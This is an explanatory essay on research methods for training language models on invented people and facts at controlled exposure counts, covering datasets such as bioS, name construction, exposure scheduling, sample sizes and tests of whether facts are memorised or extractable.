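# Training language models on invented entities at controlled exposure counts

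## What the experiments measure and why the entities are invented

Language models learn facts about people, places and events from their training text, where some facts appear thousands of times and others once. It is hard to tell how many appearances a model needs before it can use a fact. One way researchers find out is to invent a person, write one or more texts about her, add those texts to the training data a known number of times, and test the model afterwards.

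Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people for a dataset called bioS. One of them is Anya Briar Forger. Her six-sentence biography gives her birthday (October 2, 1996), birth city (Princeton, New Jersey), university (MIT), major (Communications), employer (Meta Platforms) and the city where she worked (Menlo Park, California). The places and institutions are real, but Anya is invented, so a model can learn about her only from the texts Allen-Zhu and Li produced.

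The research addresses two main questions, which can be illustrated with Anya. How many times must her birthplace appear in training before the model can give it in answer to a question? And at what point does the model have a representation of her, meaning an identifiable pattern in its internal computation that corresponds to her? Neither question has a single number as its answer, partly because wording matters as well as count. *Facts in Stats* (2025) starts from the question of how often a fact has to appear and how that depends on the variety of contexts around it.

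### How a biography enters a model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. A simple word is usually one token, while a name may take several. The average bioS biography is 73 tokens long.

During training, the model learns to predict the next token from the text so far. It assigns a probability to every token that could follow, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters, which are numbers, so that the token that did follow becomes more probable. Nobody labels "Princeton" as a birthplace or tells the model that Anya is a person. The smallest bioS model has 124 million parameters. The parameters stay fixed once training ends, so anything the model retains about Anya must be stored in them.

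In pretraining, the first and longest stage, a model starts from random parameters and is trained on a large body of text. Continued pretraining gives more of the same next-token training to a model that has already had some. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) resumed training from saved intermediate versions of OLMo, a model with public training data, and inserted passages about invented entities every 100 training steps. Fine-tuning is a shorter, later stage on a smaller and more specific dataset, often pairs of questions and answers. Researchers can add text about an invented person at any of these stages.

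The model computes a hidden state for every token at every layer. This is a vector, with 768 numbers in the smallest bioS model, that holds what the model has computed by that layer about the text up to that token. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict one property, such as a person's employer, from hidden states. If a probe can predict Anya's employer from the hidden state at the end of her name, that state contains information about her employer in a fairly simple form.

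Unlike a probe, which can find only the property its designers chose, a sparse autoencoder does not require a property to be chosen in advance. It is a separate network that learns to rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, which it also learns. Researchers then look at which texts activate a given direction, and sometimes those texts have something recognisable in common.

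### Memorised, extractable, represented

People often say "the model knows about Anya" to mean any of three different outcomes. The model has memorised her text if it can continue the text correctly when given the beginning. A fact about her is extractable if the model can give it in answer to a prompt that did not appear in training. She has a dedicated feature if some direction in the hidden states is active for her and for little else.

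Researchers do not use these words consistently. Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025), in *FictionalQA*, call the first outcome verbatim memorisation and the second factual memorisation. Chang and colleagues test an outcome between the two, which they call semantic generalisation, by having the model complete a reworded version of a training sentence. Readers therefore have to check which of these outcomes a paper measured when it reports a count for "memorisation".

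Anya's biography shows how a model can memorise a text without being able to answer questions about its facts. Suppose training contains one text about her, always with the same sentences in the same order. By the time the model has to predict "Meta Platforms", the text has already given her birthday, birth city, university and major. Together these details identify the employer, so the model can learn something like "the person with this birthday who went to MIT worked at Meta Platforms" without linking the employer to her name. It will then predict the training text perfectly, but may be unable to answer "Which company did Anya Briar Forger work for?" because the question gives only her name.

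Allen-Zhu and Li pretrained models on one biography per person until the models predicted the first token of each attribute correctly more than 99% of the time. They then fine-tuned the models on questions and answers about half of the people and tested them on the other half. Accuracy was close to zero for most attributes. It stayed very low even for a model with roughly 7,000 parameters per person that had been trained on each biography 1,350 times. The exception was the birthday, the only attribute that always came straight after the name. One such model answered 33% of the birthday questions correctly.

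The probe results support this interpretation. In the model trained on one fixed biography per person, a probe for the employer scored about 2%, barely above guessing, until the token immediately before the employer, where it scored nearly 100%. With five differently worded and ordered biographies per person, accuracy on the held-out questions averaged 96.6%, compared with 9.7% with one.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues found a similar gap between memorisation and learning with invented events. Models trained on structured outlines of the events came close to memorising the outlines, but improved less on multiple-choice questions than models trained on news articles, blog posts and other documents about the events. The comparison is confounded because there were far fewer outlines, so each was repeated at a much faster rate. The result is still evidence against assuming that a model that has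 memorised a text well has also learned its content well.

Question accuracy does not show whether a model has a dedicated feature for Anya, so this has to be tested separately. A probe may read "Meta Platforms" from the hidden state at her name, but it uses the same direction for everyone in bioS who works there, around 380 people if the employers are evenly spread. A model could therefore answer all six questions about Anya without a feature that belongs to her alone. Conceivably, a model could also have a direction that responds to her name and still be unable to give her birthplace.

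### Why counting mentions of real people is not enough

Counting how often real people appear in a training corpus and comparing the counts with accuracy takes less work than inventing entities. Researchers have done this and found a strong correlation. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the documents that mention both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. The accuracy of the 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM rose from 25% at about ten such documents to above 55% at about 10,000. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports the same upward trend across several languages and six intermediate versions of OLMo.

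These studies cannot give a reliable exposure count for a single fact. When Kandpal and colleagues read a sample of 300 of their matched documents, 33% contained enough to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant. A count of ten documents might therefore include only three that state the fact. Searching by name causes further errors. *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the Buffalo Bills, an American football team that texts also call "Buffalo", "the Bills" or just "the team". A search for the full name misses many mentions, and a search for "Buffalo" brings in the city. The precision of such string searches fell as low as 27% in the paper's tests.

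Better counting would not solve the larger problem that famous people differ from obscure ones in more than their number of mentions. Someone with 10,000 mentions also has each fact worded in many more ways, more aliases, and more surrounding facts about family, colleagues and places. In natural text all of these increase together, and any of them might explain what a model learns. The facts themselves may differ too. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) points out that it is hard to tell from an observational study whether a model memorised a sentence because it was repeated or because it was simple.

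A model may also answer correctly for reasons unrelated to the texts that the researcher counted. The test question itself could be in the training data, since the web is full of quizzes. Allen-Zhu and Li note that deleting exact matches would not be enough, because the same question about Abraham Lincoln's birth city could remain in French, in bad grammar, or as a question about where he grew up. Or the model may be guessing. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, discuss the physicist Enrico Fermi, whose name alone suggests an Italian birthplace and makes Rome a likely guess.

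Kandpal and colleagues tested for some of the hidden differences that might explain their correlation. Human annotators, given the background text, were most accurate on the questions with few relevant documents, so the rare questions were probably not just harder. The researchers also deleted all the relevant documents for a sample of questions, which made up about 30% of the corpus, and trained a second model on the rest. Its accuracy dropped sharply on questions that had lost many documents. This is good evidence that the documents cause the correct answers. But the deletion removed every mention, wording and neighbouring fact at once, so we cannot tell from it how much each contributed or at what point another mention starts to matter. Elazar and colleagues avoid retraining by estimating causal effects from existing data, but their estimates depend on a causal diagram they drew themselves.

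With invented entities, a researcher can vary the exposure count and keep the rest the same. The researcher can randomly assign a few thousand people like Anya to get one, ten or a hundred exposures, so that each group has about the same proportion of easy names and unusual cities. Each person has one name, the same six attributes and, if the researcher chooses, the same number of wordings. Anya's birth city is picked at random from 200, so her name doesn't help predict it. The researcher wrote the biographies and knows what else is in the training data, so the test questions can be kept out of it.

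Wei and colleagues carried this over to pretraining on ordinary web text. They randomly assigned texts, including biographies of made-up people, to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, and removed 7,540 web documents that matched any inserted text, so that each assigned count would be the true count. The names in the biographies fit the nationalities, so a model can guess some attributes of people it never trained on. Its accuracy on the people assigned zero appearances measures how often such guesses are correct.

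Even when the entities are invented, a model's score can rise for reasons other than learning the facts. Kirchenbauer and colleagues had a language model write their documents, and kept for the multiple-choice test only the questions that this model could not answer without the documents. They then trained on two-thirds of the invented events. Scores on questions about the omitted third rose almost as much as scores on the rest. Part of the gain evidently came from the style and typical content of the documents, and without the omitted events for comparison, the researchers would have credited all of it to learned facts. *Position* (2026), a survey and argument about the study of training, similarly warns that when a model seems to have memorised a text after seeing it once, it has often reconstructed the text from a template. For a biography, this means scoring "Princeton", which the model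 cannot work out from the template, and ignoring the stock words around it.

### Exposures, passes and thresholds

An exposure is one training occurrence of a text that states a given fact, and a pass is one complete run through the training data. Suppose five different biographies of Anya each give her birthplace, and the model is trained for 20 passes. Her birthplace then has an exposure count of 100 and a wording variety of five. One biography over 100 passes also gives an exposure count of 100, but a wording variety of one. A duplicate repeats an earlier text word for word, while a paraphrase states the same fact in other words or another order.

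*What the Loss Curve Misses* (2026) generates a new biography for each exposure of an invented person, with six sentences in random order and five possible templates for each sentence. A person with eight exposures therefore appears in more wordings than a person with one, so the number of exposures and the variety of wording rise together, as they do for celebrities. Some wording also repeats. Because the birthplace sentence has only five templates, at least three of its eight occurrences reuse an earlier wording, even when no two biographies match. This design is reasonable for a study of rare facts, but it does not isolate the effect of repetition.

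An exposure threshold is the number of exposures at which a given measure reaches a given level under given training conditions. The number means little unless the measure, level and conditions are stated. Researchers have to choose the level because a model usually doesn't learn a fact at a single moment. Chang and colleagues tracked the probability of the correct words through training and found that it jumped after each exposure and then fell until the next one, while rising overall.

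Even within one model, the number of exposures needed to learn a fact depends on how learning is measured. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) fine-tuned eight models on invented facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. The models could confirm a cure named in the question long before they could name the cure themselves, and one of the eight never closed the gap. The rest of the training data also matters. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026), models gave no correct answers to list-style requests for facts that had appeared only as plain statements. The score on those facts rose to 74% when a fifth of the target facts, none of which were tested, appeared in request form. Wei and colleagues found that the same number of duplicates left a weaker trace in a corpus of 500 billion tokens than in one of 100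 billion.

Published counts can therefore differ without contradicting each other. *Are Pretrained Language Models Symbolic Reasoners Over Knowledge?* (2020) reports that BERT, an early model that learns by filling in missing words, had almost no success on facts that occurred fewer than 15 times and 80% success on facts that occurred 100 times. In the experiments of Wei and colleagues, a model with 8 billion parameters recovered personal details with nearly 100% accuracy after 16 duplicates, but only if the prompt supplied much of the rest of the biography. It did much worse with the name alone. Allen-Zhu and Li's models still failed most questions after 1,350 exposures to a single fixed text. The number of mentions a model needs to learn about an entity such as Anya depends on how the mentions differ, what surrounds them in training, and what question the model is asked.

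## Constructing invented entities and assigning exposure counts

Allen-Zhu and Li made Anya Briar Forger by drawing at random from lists. Her first and middle names came from lists of 400 names each and her last name from a list of 1,000, which allows 160 million full names. Among 100,000 people, about 31 pairs would share a full name by chance, so the researchers redrew until every name was unique. They also drew a birth year from 1900 to 2099, a month and a day from 1 to 28. Her birth city came from a list of 200 American cities, her university from 300, her major from 100 and her employer from 263 companies. Every entry in a list was equally likely, and each draw was independent. Her work city, the only attribute they did not draw, is the city where her employer has its headquarters.

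Some of the resulting biographies make little sense. For example, Carlos Jameson Stokes was born in November 2088 but has already graduated from Oklahoma State University and worked for United Airlines. This does no harm in bioS, because the model starts from random parameters and has no other information about the year 2088. It might matter if a researcher used the same biographies to further train a model already trained on web text.

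Each biography has one sentence per attribute, and Allen-Zhu and Li picked each sentence's template at random from between 46 and 52 options. That allows about 13 billion combinations even with the sentences in a fixed order. Some templates state the fact less plainly than others: "She had employment prospects at Johnson & Johnson" counts as an exposure of her employer, though it does not strictly mean that she worked there. In the basic version, each person has one biography, with the full name in the first sentence and a pronoun in the other five. Fifteen other versions combine up to three changes: two or five biographies per person with newly drawn templates, sentences in random order, and the full name in place of every pronoun.

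### How much there is to learn about each person

Picking out one of *n* equally likely values takes log₂ *n* bits, where one bit is the information in one fair coin toss. Anya's birth city is one of 200, so it carries log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits. The same calculation works for the other attributes.

| Attribute | Possible values | Bits | Success rate of the best blind guess | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
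| Birthday | 67,200 | 16.0 | 0.0015% | 46 |
| Birth city | 200 | 7.6 | 0.5% | 49 |
| University | 300 | 8.2 | 0.3% | 49 |
| Major | 100 | 6.6 | 1% | 52 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.0 | 0.4% | 47 |
| Work city | fixed by employer | 0 | 13.7% | 48 |

The total is 46.6 bits per person (the rounded figures in the table add up to slightly less), or 4.66 million bits for all of bioS. Researchers can compare this figure with a model's parameter count to study how much the model can store.

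The work city adds nothing to the total because the employer determines it. A model that can name Anya's employer needs only a list of 263 headquarters to find her work city, and that list is the same for everybody. The work city is also by far the easiest attribute to guess. Since 13.7% of the companies have their headquarters in New York, a model that always answers "New York, NY" gets 13.7% of the work cities right without learning anything about anyone. If it also makes the best guess for the other five attributes, its mean accuracy across all six is about 2.7%. Scoring only the first token of an answer makes guessing even easier, since several university names begin with "University of California".

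The figure of 46.6 bits holds only because the draws are independent. Real facts often depend on one another. This caused difficulties for Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022), who tried to find the training texts that had taught a model a given fact in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*. A model may infer that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii from a text that mentions only Honolulu. It may also have been close to the right answer before it trained on the text. The researchers therefore built a second dataset from 5,000 entities with numbers for names, and linked them at random through 37 relations into 50,000 facts, so that no fact helps to predict another.

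Inventing names does not by itself stop a model from inferring a fact from related ones. In *Latent Taxonomies*, Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) gave eight entities nonsense names and arranged them in a tree, so that entities on the same branch shared properties. They then trained models on sentences about these entities. When a further property appeared in training for only one entity, the models assigned it a higher probability for that entity's closest relative than they assigned to properties from other branches. This difference disappeared when the researchers left out the shared properties. A researcher who wants a question to measure only learned facts also has to break the links between facts.

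### Texts from a language model and facts from nonsense words

Template sentences don't read like ordinary prose on the web, so Allen-Zhu and Li also produced bioR, in which Llama, a language model from Meta, wrote the biographies of the same 100,000 people. Their prompts varied in wording, but each listed a person's six attributes and asked for a 50-word biography. If an attribute was missing, they had Llama write the biography again. The biographies average 72.3 tokens, close to the 73.0 in bioS, but the order of the facts varies and the sentences are more natural.

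Llama also added details that weren't in the lists. It made Nicole Kevin Pratt a vice president at Procter & Gamble with a husband and three children, and gave Hunter Bennett Kenny, born in 2033, an internship with Senator Chuck Schumer. The 46.6 bits therefore cover only part of what a bioR biography contains, and two biographies of the same person could contradict each other in the details Llama made up. The listed facts are also worded more loosely. Anya's bioR biography gives her employer as Meta Platforms in one sentence and refers to "Facebook's team" in another. These biographies are more realistic, but a researcher is somewhat less certain of what each one states.

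GPT-4 wrote passages for Chang and colleagues, and Kirchenbauer and colleagues generated webtext-like documents about invented events. These texts weren't built from lists of equally likely values, so researchers can't calculate their information content or how often a guess would be right. They have to estimate the guessing rate by testing a model that never trained on the texts.

Davidson and colleagues instead built each fact from two invented names and a relation, as in the one about the cure Hoibalbali. They made 25 facts in each of six categories, including medicine, politics and religion, and had language models write ten sentences for each fact. Such answers are nearly impossible to guess, but the model also has to learn to produce them. Each city in bioS is the birthplace of about 500 people, so the model is trained to write "Princeton, NJ" many times, whereas "Hoibalbali" occurs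 only in the sentences for its own fact. I would therefore expect a model to need more exposures to write the name of the cure than to write Anya's birthplace, other things being equal.

Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, combined invented names with ordinary answers. They wrote 64 fact templates by hand and had a language model fill each one 32 times, which gave 2,048 facts such as "Arqous is a spice extracted from celery stalks". A second model turned each fact into 200 to 300 texts of about 20 tokens per language, including blog posts, advertisements and forum replies. One of them recommends a little Arqous in soups and stews. Each fact has five test questions with four options each, so random guessing would score 25%.

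### Names

Researchers who study a model's internal state usually read it at the last token of a name, because only then has the model processed the whole name. Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026), in *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, did this to test whether a model distinguishes real entities from made-up ones, and Sobotka and colleagues did it to recover their tree. The end of the name therefore matters. In bioS, about 100 people share each last name, so the hidden states of all the Forgers differ at that token only through what the model has carried over from the first and middle names. If a researcher compared Anya only with people who have other last names, a direction that is active for every Forger could be mistaken for one specific to her. The problem is more extreme for the numbered entities of Akyürek and colleagues. The fourth one appears as "4-entity", "entity-4", "IV-entity" and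 "entity-IV", so half of its forms end in the same word as the names of 4,999 others.

Using nonsense words as names avoids shared surnames. Sobotka and colleagues used Wuggy, a program that derives pronounceable non-words from English, and got names such as "ruper" and "bisder". But a tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, usually has no single token for such a word, so it splits the word into pieces that also occur in real words. The number of pieces varies by name and by tokenizer. Random assignment evens out these token counts across large exposure groups, but in small groups it is safer to match them by hand.

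A model may already have seen ordinary names in training. Anya Forger, for example, is also a character in the manga series *Spy × Family*. This makes no difference to a model trained only on bioS, but it could affect one trained on web text. Gaber and colleagues made a second dataset with common human names, drawn from lists of 100 first names and 100 last names. Without any exposure, a model answered 60% of the questions about these people correctly, compared with 34% for the dataset with mostly made-up names. After many exposures, the scores levelled off at 87% for the common names and 96% for the mostly made-up ones. Using common names therefore reduced the useful range from 62 points to 27 and made the estimates noisier.

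The names are probably not the whole reason for the high starting score. Gaber and colleagues suspect either overlap with real people or the quality of the generated facts. A language model filled in a plausible value for each person's attributes, and another model may well assign the same value a high probability. The name lists also allow only 10,000 full names, so around 210 pairs among the 2,048 facts would share a name unless the researchers excluded repeats. bioS has neither problem.

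### Checking that a name is new

The standard check is to search the training corpus for the name with an n-gram index, which counts how often any sequence of tokens occurs. Srinivas and colleagues had a language model invent names with similar backgrounds to the real ones, such as Australian-sounding names to replace the name of an Australian cyclist. They then searched for a sample of the invented names in the Pile, the public corpus used to train the Pythia models. The median number of occurrences was 0 to 2 for invented names and 112 to 1,989 for real entities, depending on the type of fact.

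That is a large gap, but a median of two means that at least half of those names occur twice or more. Two stray occurrences are negligible if an entity has 1,000 exposures, but not if it has only one. They are also unlikely to count as exposures to the invented fact, since a text about a real namesake will not give the invented birthplace. It may give a different one, which would compete with the fact the model is supposed to learn. The researchers searched for 1,000 real and made-up entities per type of fact and did not check the rest. Their made-up names occurred most often among the facts linking people to places, and their probe was worst at separating known from unknown entities on those facts. They suggest that the overlap may be the reason.

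Jung and Gonen (2026) used a stricter check in *PhantomBench*. They invented more than 60,000 terms and entities, such as a conference called "Methods in Intelligent Human", and discarded every candidate with an exact match in Dolma, a public corpus of more than 2.3 trillion tokens. Because the index is case-sensitive, they searched for each name in four forms: as generated, in capitals, in lower case and with initial capitals. An exact-match search can still miss misspellings and texts that leave out a middle name.

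A count of zero also applies only to the corpus searched, and many developers do not publish their training data. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a fallback, which is to generate names from the letter-pair statistics of real names and then screen them against a geographical database, web searches and English word lists. The paper acknowledges that this cannot guarantee the names are absent from the training data. A researcher who can choose the model does better to pick one with a public corpus and search it for every name. A researcher training a model from scratch can also keep a name that appears in the corpus and delete the matching documents, as Wei and colleagues did.

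### Setting the exposure counts

Gaber and colleagues found that accuracy rose steeply over the first 300 or so exposures and levelled off at around 1,000, roughly following a logarithmic curve. If counts were evenly spaced, most groups would fall on the flat part of the curve, so researchers usually multiply the count from one group to the next. Wei and colleagues increase it fourfold each time, from 1 to 256. Gaber and colleagues used 20, 100 and 1,000, which covers the upper part of the curve but provides little information about the effect of the first few exposures.

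Both also had a group with zero exposures, and the 34% and 60% above come from those groups. If Gaber and colleagues had assumed the theoretical 25% instead, they would have attributed the excess over 25% to learning. The zero-exposure group has to come from the same random assignment as the other groups.

The number of times a fact appears can differ from the number planned. Gaber and colleagues inserted each text with a fixed probability at every opportunity. In a representative run, facts with a target of 1,000 exposures had a standard deviation of 32, which is negligible, but facts with a target of 20 had a standard deviation of 5, so about one in twenty of those would fall outside the range from 10 to 30. At a target of one exposure, the method would break down, because roughly 37% of the facts would never appear and 26% would appear twice or more. For low counts, it is better to place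 an exact number of copies at random positions, or at least to record the actual counts and analyse those.

Timing is harder to separate from the count. The smaller models of Gaber and colleagues trained for 4,600 steps. If exposures come at random times, a fact shown 1,000 times last appears about 5 steps before the end of training on average, and a fact shown 20 times about 220 steps before the end. Chang and colleagues found that the probability a model assigns to a fact falls after each exposure, so frequent facts may do better partly because the model has had less time to forget them. One remedy is to stop all exposures at the same step, continue training on other text, and test after a fixed delay. Sobotka and colleagues used such a schedule, with invented facts in every batch for the first 5,000 steps and none for the next 5,000. During the second half, the models lost the pattern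 they had learned, so results from this kind of schedule depend on the length of the delay.

The total amount of training should also stay the same. If one model trains on 100 exposures per person and another on 1,000, with nothing else in the data, the second model trains ten times as long. Putting all the groups into one training run avoids this difference. When the comparison needs separate models, other text can be added to the shorter run to make the lengths equal. Wei and colleagues cut each training sequence back to its original length after inserting a text, so their models with and without the insertions trained on the same number of tokens.

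### Varying count and wording separately

*Facts in Stats* describes a training set as a matrix with a row for each template and a column for each fact, where each cell holds the frequency with which that fact appears in that template. If the cells hold counts, the sum of a column is the fact's exposure count, and the number of nonzero cells in the column is its wording variety. A researcher can change one without the other, provided that a fact never has more wordings than exposures.

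A crossed design assigns people at random to combinations of the two. The table below shows one possible plan, in which each cell gives the number of times each wording of a fact would appear.

| Exposure count | 1 wording | 4 wordings | 16 wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | – | – |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | – |
| 16 | 16 | 4 | 1 |
| 64 | 64 | 16 | 4 |
| 256 | 256 | 64 | 16 |

Comparing cells in a row shows the effect of wording at a fixed exposure count, and comparing cells in a column shows the effect of more exposures to the same wordings. If every exposure used a new wording, the experiment would cover only the cells that contain a 1. bioS has enough templates for 16 distinct wordings of each fact, with about 30 left over for testing. Each person's templates must be assigned without repeats, because drawing them independently at random for five biographies gives about 19% of people the same birth-city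 sentence at least twice.

Allen-Zhu and Li's comparison corresponds to a single row of such a table. Their standard bioS run had 80,000 steps with 96 sequences of 512 tokens, or about 540 biographies per person. The basic version repeated one text about 540 times, while the version with five biographies repeated each about 108 times. The exposure count was the same, so additional exposures cannot explain why five biographies led to much higher question accuracy. The order of the sentences changed along with the wording, so the comparison does not separate their effects. Gaber and colleagues ran a full crossed design, but they crossed exposure counts in two languages rather than count and wording. They combined 0, 20, 100 and 1,000 exposures in one language with the same four counts in the other, and put 128 facts in each of the 16 cells.

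Sharing one model across all the cells seriously complicates the results. Allen-Zhu and Li added a second population of 100,000 people, with five biographies each, to the pretraining data. Accuracy on the original people, whose single biographies stayed the same, rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. People with many wordings can evidently change how the model stores everyone else. In a shared model, the column for one wording would therefore measure accuracy on people with one wording when others in the training data have several. Measuring the effect of one wording by itself requires a separate model in which nobody has more than one.

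### How many tokens and how many people

Giving each of the 100,000 people in bioS 1,000 exposures, at 73 tokens per biography, would take about 7.3 billion tokens. That is roughly the number of tokens used to train the smaller models of Gaber and colleagues, which have 360 million parameters and took 24 GPU-hours. Training would take far more compute if the biographies were a small part of a corpus of ordinary text. At a mixing ratio of 1%, the full corpus would need 730 billion tokens.

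Few questions require so many people. The number depends on how precisely the researcher wants to measure accuracy at each exposure count. For a margin of error *d* at 95% confidence and a true accuracy *p*, the number of independent facts is

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

With *p* at 50%, where the uncertainty is greatest, and a margin of 5 percentage points, this gives 385 facts. Six facts about one person contain less information than six facts about six people, because a model that can give Anya's university is more likely to be able to give her employer too. So 65 people with six facts each are not enough. If *m* is the number of facts per person and *ρ* the correlation between them, the required number of facts grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. For six facts per person and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 3.5, which gives about 1,350 facts, or 225 people, per exposure count.

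The correlation is a guess until someone has run a pilot experiment. The number of people needed ranges from 65 at a correlation of zero to 385 at a correlation of one. Dropping the work city, which largely repeats the employer, leaves five facts per person and raises the number only from 225 to 231 if the correlation stays the same. Comparing groups requires more people, because the margin on the difference between two groups of 225 is about 7 points, and reducing it to 5 takes 450 people in each.

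Some published experiments are small by this measure. Davidson and colleagues used 25 facts per category, which gives a margin of about 20 points for a single category and 8 points for all 150 facts together. Gaber and colleagues used 128 facts per cell and asked five questions about each, which gives a margin between 4 and 9 points per cell, depending on how closely the answers to the five questions agree. However, they estimated the effect of exposure from all 2,048 facts at once rather than from single cells.

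The crossed design above has 12 cells, or 13 groups with the people who have no exposures. At 225 people per group, it needs 2,925 people and about 17 million tokens of biographies, which is few enough to repeat the training run. Repeating it is necessary because the margins apply to only one trained model. A second run with different starting parameters and data order may give a different curve, and adding people to the first run doesn't show how different. Sobotka and colleagues ran most of their experiments three times and generated a new set of nonsense words each time, so that neither one training run nor one set of names could determine the result.

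## Measuring whether a fact can be extracted

After training a model on biographies with known exposure counts, a researcher must decide what qualifies as learning a fact. Some tests only require the model to continue a text it trained on, while others require it to combine the fact with other information. A model usually passes the easier tests after fewer exposures, so the number of exposures needed to learn a fact depends on the test.

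### From loss to inference

Loss on the training text is the weakest measure. The loss on each token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigned to that token. If a model assigns equal probability to each of the 200 birth cities in bioS, its loss on Anya's birth city is ln 200, or about 5.3. The loss falls to zero if the model assigns probability 1 to Princeton, her birth city. Loss is useful at low exposure counts because it can change after a single exposure, well before the model's answers do.

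A low loss does not mean that the model can use the fact. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on twenty invented facts, one after another, and tracked the log-probability of a sentence stating each fact. In 54 cases where they had trained on repeated statements, the model failed every question about the fact at the end. The median case still kept 69% of the original rise in log-probability, so most of these facts would have seemed at least partly learned if judged by loss alone.

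First-token accuracy is the share of facts for which the model's most probable next token is the first token of the right answer. In a biography, it has the same weakness as loss, because earlier sentences can reveal the answer. The first token is also easier to guess than the full answer. In the bioS experiments of Allen-Zhu and Li, always guessing the most common first token is right for 37% of universities, compared with 0.3% when guessing the full name. For birthdays, the first token is the month, so one guess in twelve is right.

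A harder test is to have the model complete a reworded sentence, though the difficulty depends on which words change. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* describes a model trained on invented capitals, always in the form "The capital of X is Y". The model was right 99.5% of the time with the training wording and 98.7% with "I know that" in front of it. Changing the prompt to "X's capital is" reduced accuracy to 3.9%, and replacing the final "is" with a colon reduced it to 2.4%. Across sixteen prompts, accuracy rose with the number of words just before the answer that matched the training sentence, from 2% with one word to 42% with two, 59% with three and 97% with four. A reworded prompt that keeps the last four words therefore mostly tests memorisation.

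The threshold can differ greatly from one prompt to another. The same model scored zero with a list-style prompt ("- Capital of X:"), even after four times as much training, so the experiment found no threshold for that prompt.

Researchers usually test whether a fact can be extracted by asking the model a question it has not seen and letting it answer freely. The result depends partly on how the answers are graded. Allen-Zhu and Li accepted only exact matches, with no credit for synonyms or partial answers. O'Neill and colleagues graded each answer both strictly and leniently. For example, one of their facts is that the metal Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C, and one question is whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. An answer that only restates the fact passes under lenient grading, but under strict grading it must conclude that the vessel would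 melt. For models trained on repeated statements, lenient scores were 26 to 28 percentage points higher than strict ones.

The Zorvathine question also tests inference, the most demanding of these measures, because the model has to combine the invented fact with the temperature of liquid nitrogen. In a companion paper, Allen-Zhu and Li tested inference on models that could already give birth dates and majors almost perfectly. They fine-tuned one to answer whether a person was born in an even-numbered month. After fine-tuning on 10,000 people, it answered correctly for 75.9% of the others, compared with 50% for guessing. With 50,000 people, accuracy rose to 95.3%. Comparing two people's majors on an arbitrary ranking was harder. Even with 50,000 people, accuracy was 53.9%, against 50.5% for guessing, but it rose to 99.6% when the model first wrote down both majors. A model can therefore fail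 an inference test even when it can recall the facts, so a researcher should report whether the model could write out intermediate steps.

### The held-out-people test

A model pretrained only on biographies has never processed a question. If it fails to answer "Which company did Anya Briar Forger work for?", it may lack the fact, or it may not treat the sentence as a request for an employer. Allen-Zhu and Li separate these explanations as follows:

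1. They pretrain the model on the biographies of all 100,000 people.
2. They divide the people into two equal groups.
3. They fine-tune the model on six questions and answers about each person in one group, 300,000 pairs in all.
4. They ask the same six questions about the people in the other group, whose facts the model has met only in biographies.

Fine-tuning makes the form of the questions familiar, so only the names are new in the final step. If the model fails there, unfamiliar questions are no longer a good explanation. The score on the group used for fine-tuning can't replace this test. With full fine-tuning, that score was nearly perfect even when held-out accuracy was close to zero, because the model had memorised the answers.

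Allen-Zhu and Li also checked whether fine-tuning had damaged facts that the model could otherwise have given. They repeated the fine-tuning with LoRA, which keeps the original parameters fixed and trains a small addition to them, and held-out accuracy improved only slightly. The same fine-tuning procedure worked when pretraining had included varied biographies, so it can teach a model to look up facts about people held out of fine-tuning. The near-zero scores must therefore come mainly from how the model stored the facts during pretraining.

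An easier check works for a model that already follows instructions. O'Neill and colleagues put the fact into the prompt along with the question. Under lenient grading, the original model scored 91% with the fact in the prompt and 4% without it. It evidently understood most of the questions, so their wording did not cause most of the later failures.

*Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* reverses the order of the held-out-people test. One model first trained on 1,000 capitals in five forms, including questions and commands, while another trained on the same capitals only as statements. Both then trained identically on 1,000 new capitals, all as statements. With the list-style prompt, which neither had trained on, the model with the varied earlier training gave 97.7% of the new capitals and the other gave none. The second model had stored the facts too, since it gave 96.3% of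 the capitals in response to the same prompt when the researchers replaced its hidden state just before the answer with the one that the training wording produced.

### Putting the questions into pretraining

Allen-Zhu and Li also tried "mixed training", in which the pretraining data includes questions about half the people from the start, with four question entries for every biography. In bioS with one biography per person, accuracy on the held-out people was 86.6%, compared with 9.7% when the questions came after pretraining. In bioR, where Llama wrote the biographies, mixed training gave 77.7%.

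The order of learning suggests why. Allen-Zhu and Li tracked the two groups separately during training. Accuracy rose first on the questions about the included people, and then on those people's biographies. Accuracy on the held-out people's biographies took considerably longer to catch up, and the model began to answer questions about them only after that. Each person in both groups had one biography, and all the biographies were sampled equally often. If the model had learned mainly from the biographies, its accuracy on them should have risen at about the same rate in both groups.

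The included people were ahead because the model had already learned their facts from the questions. A question gives only a name before the answer, so the model has to link the fact to the name and can't use the shortcuts that a fixed biography offers. It then seems to have learned to store the other biographies in a similar way. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to a student who prepares from past exam papers.

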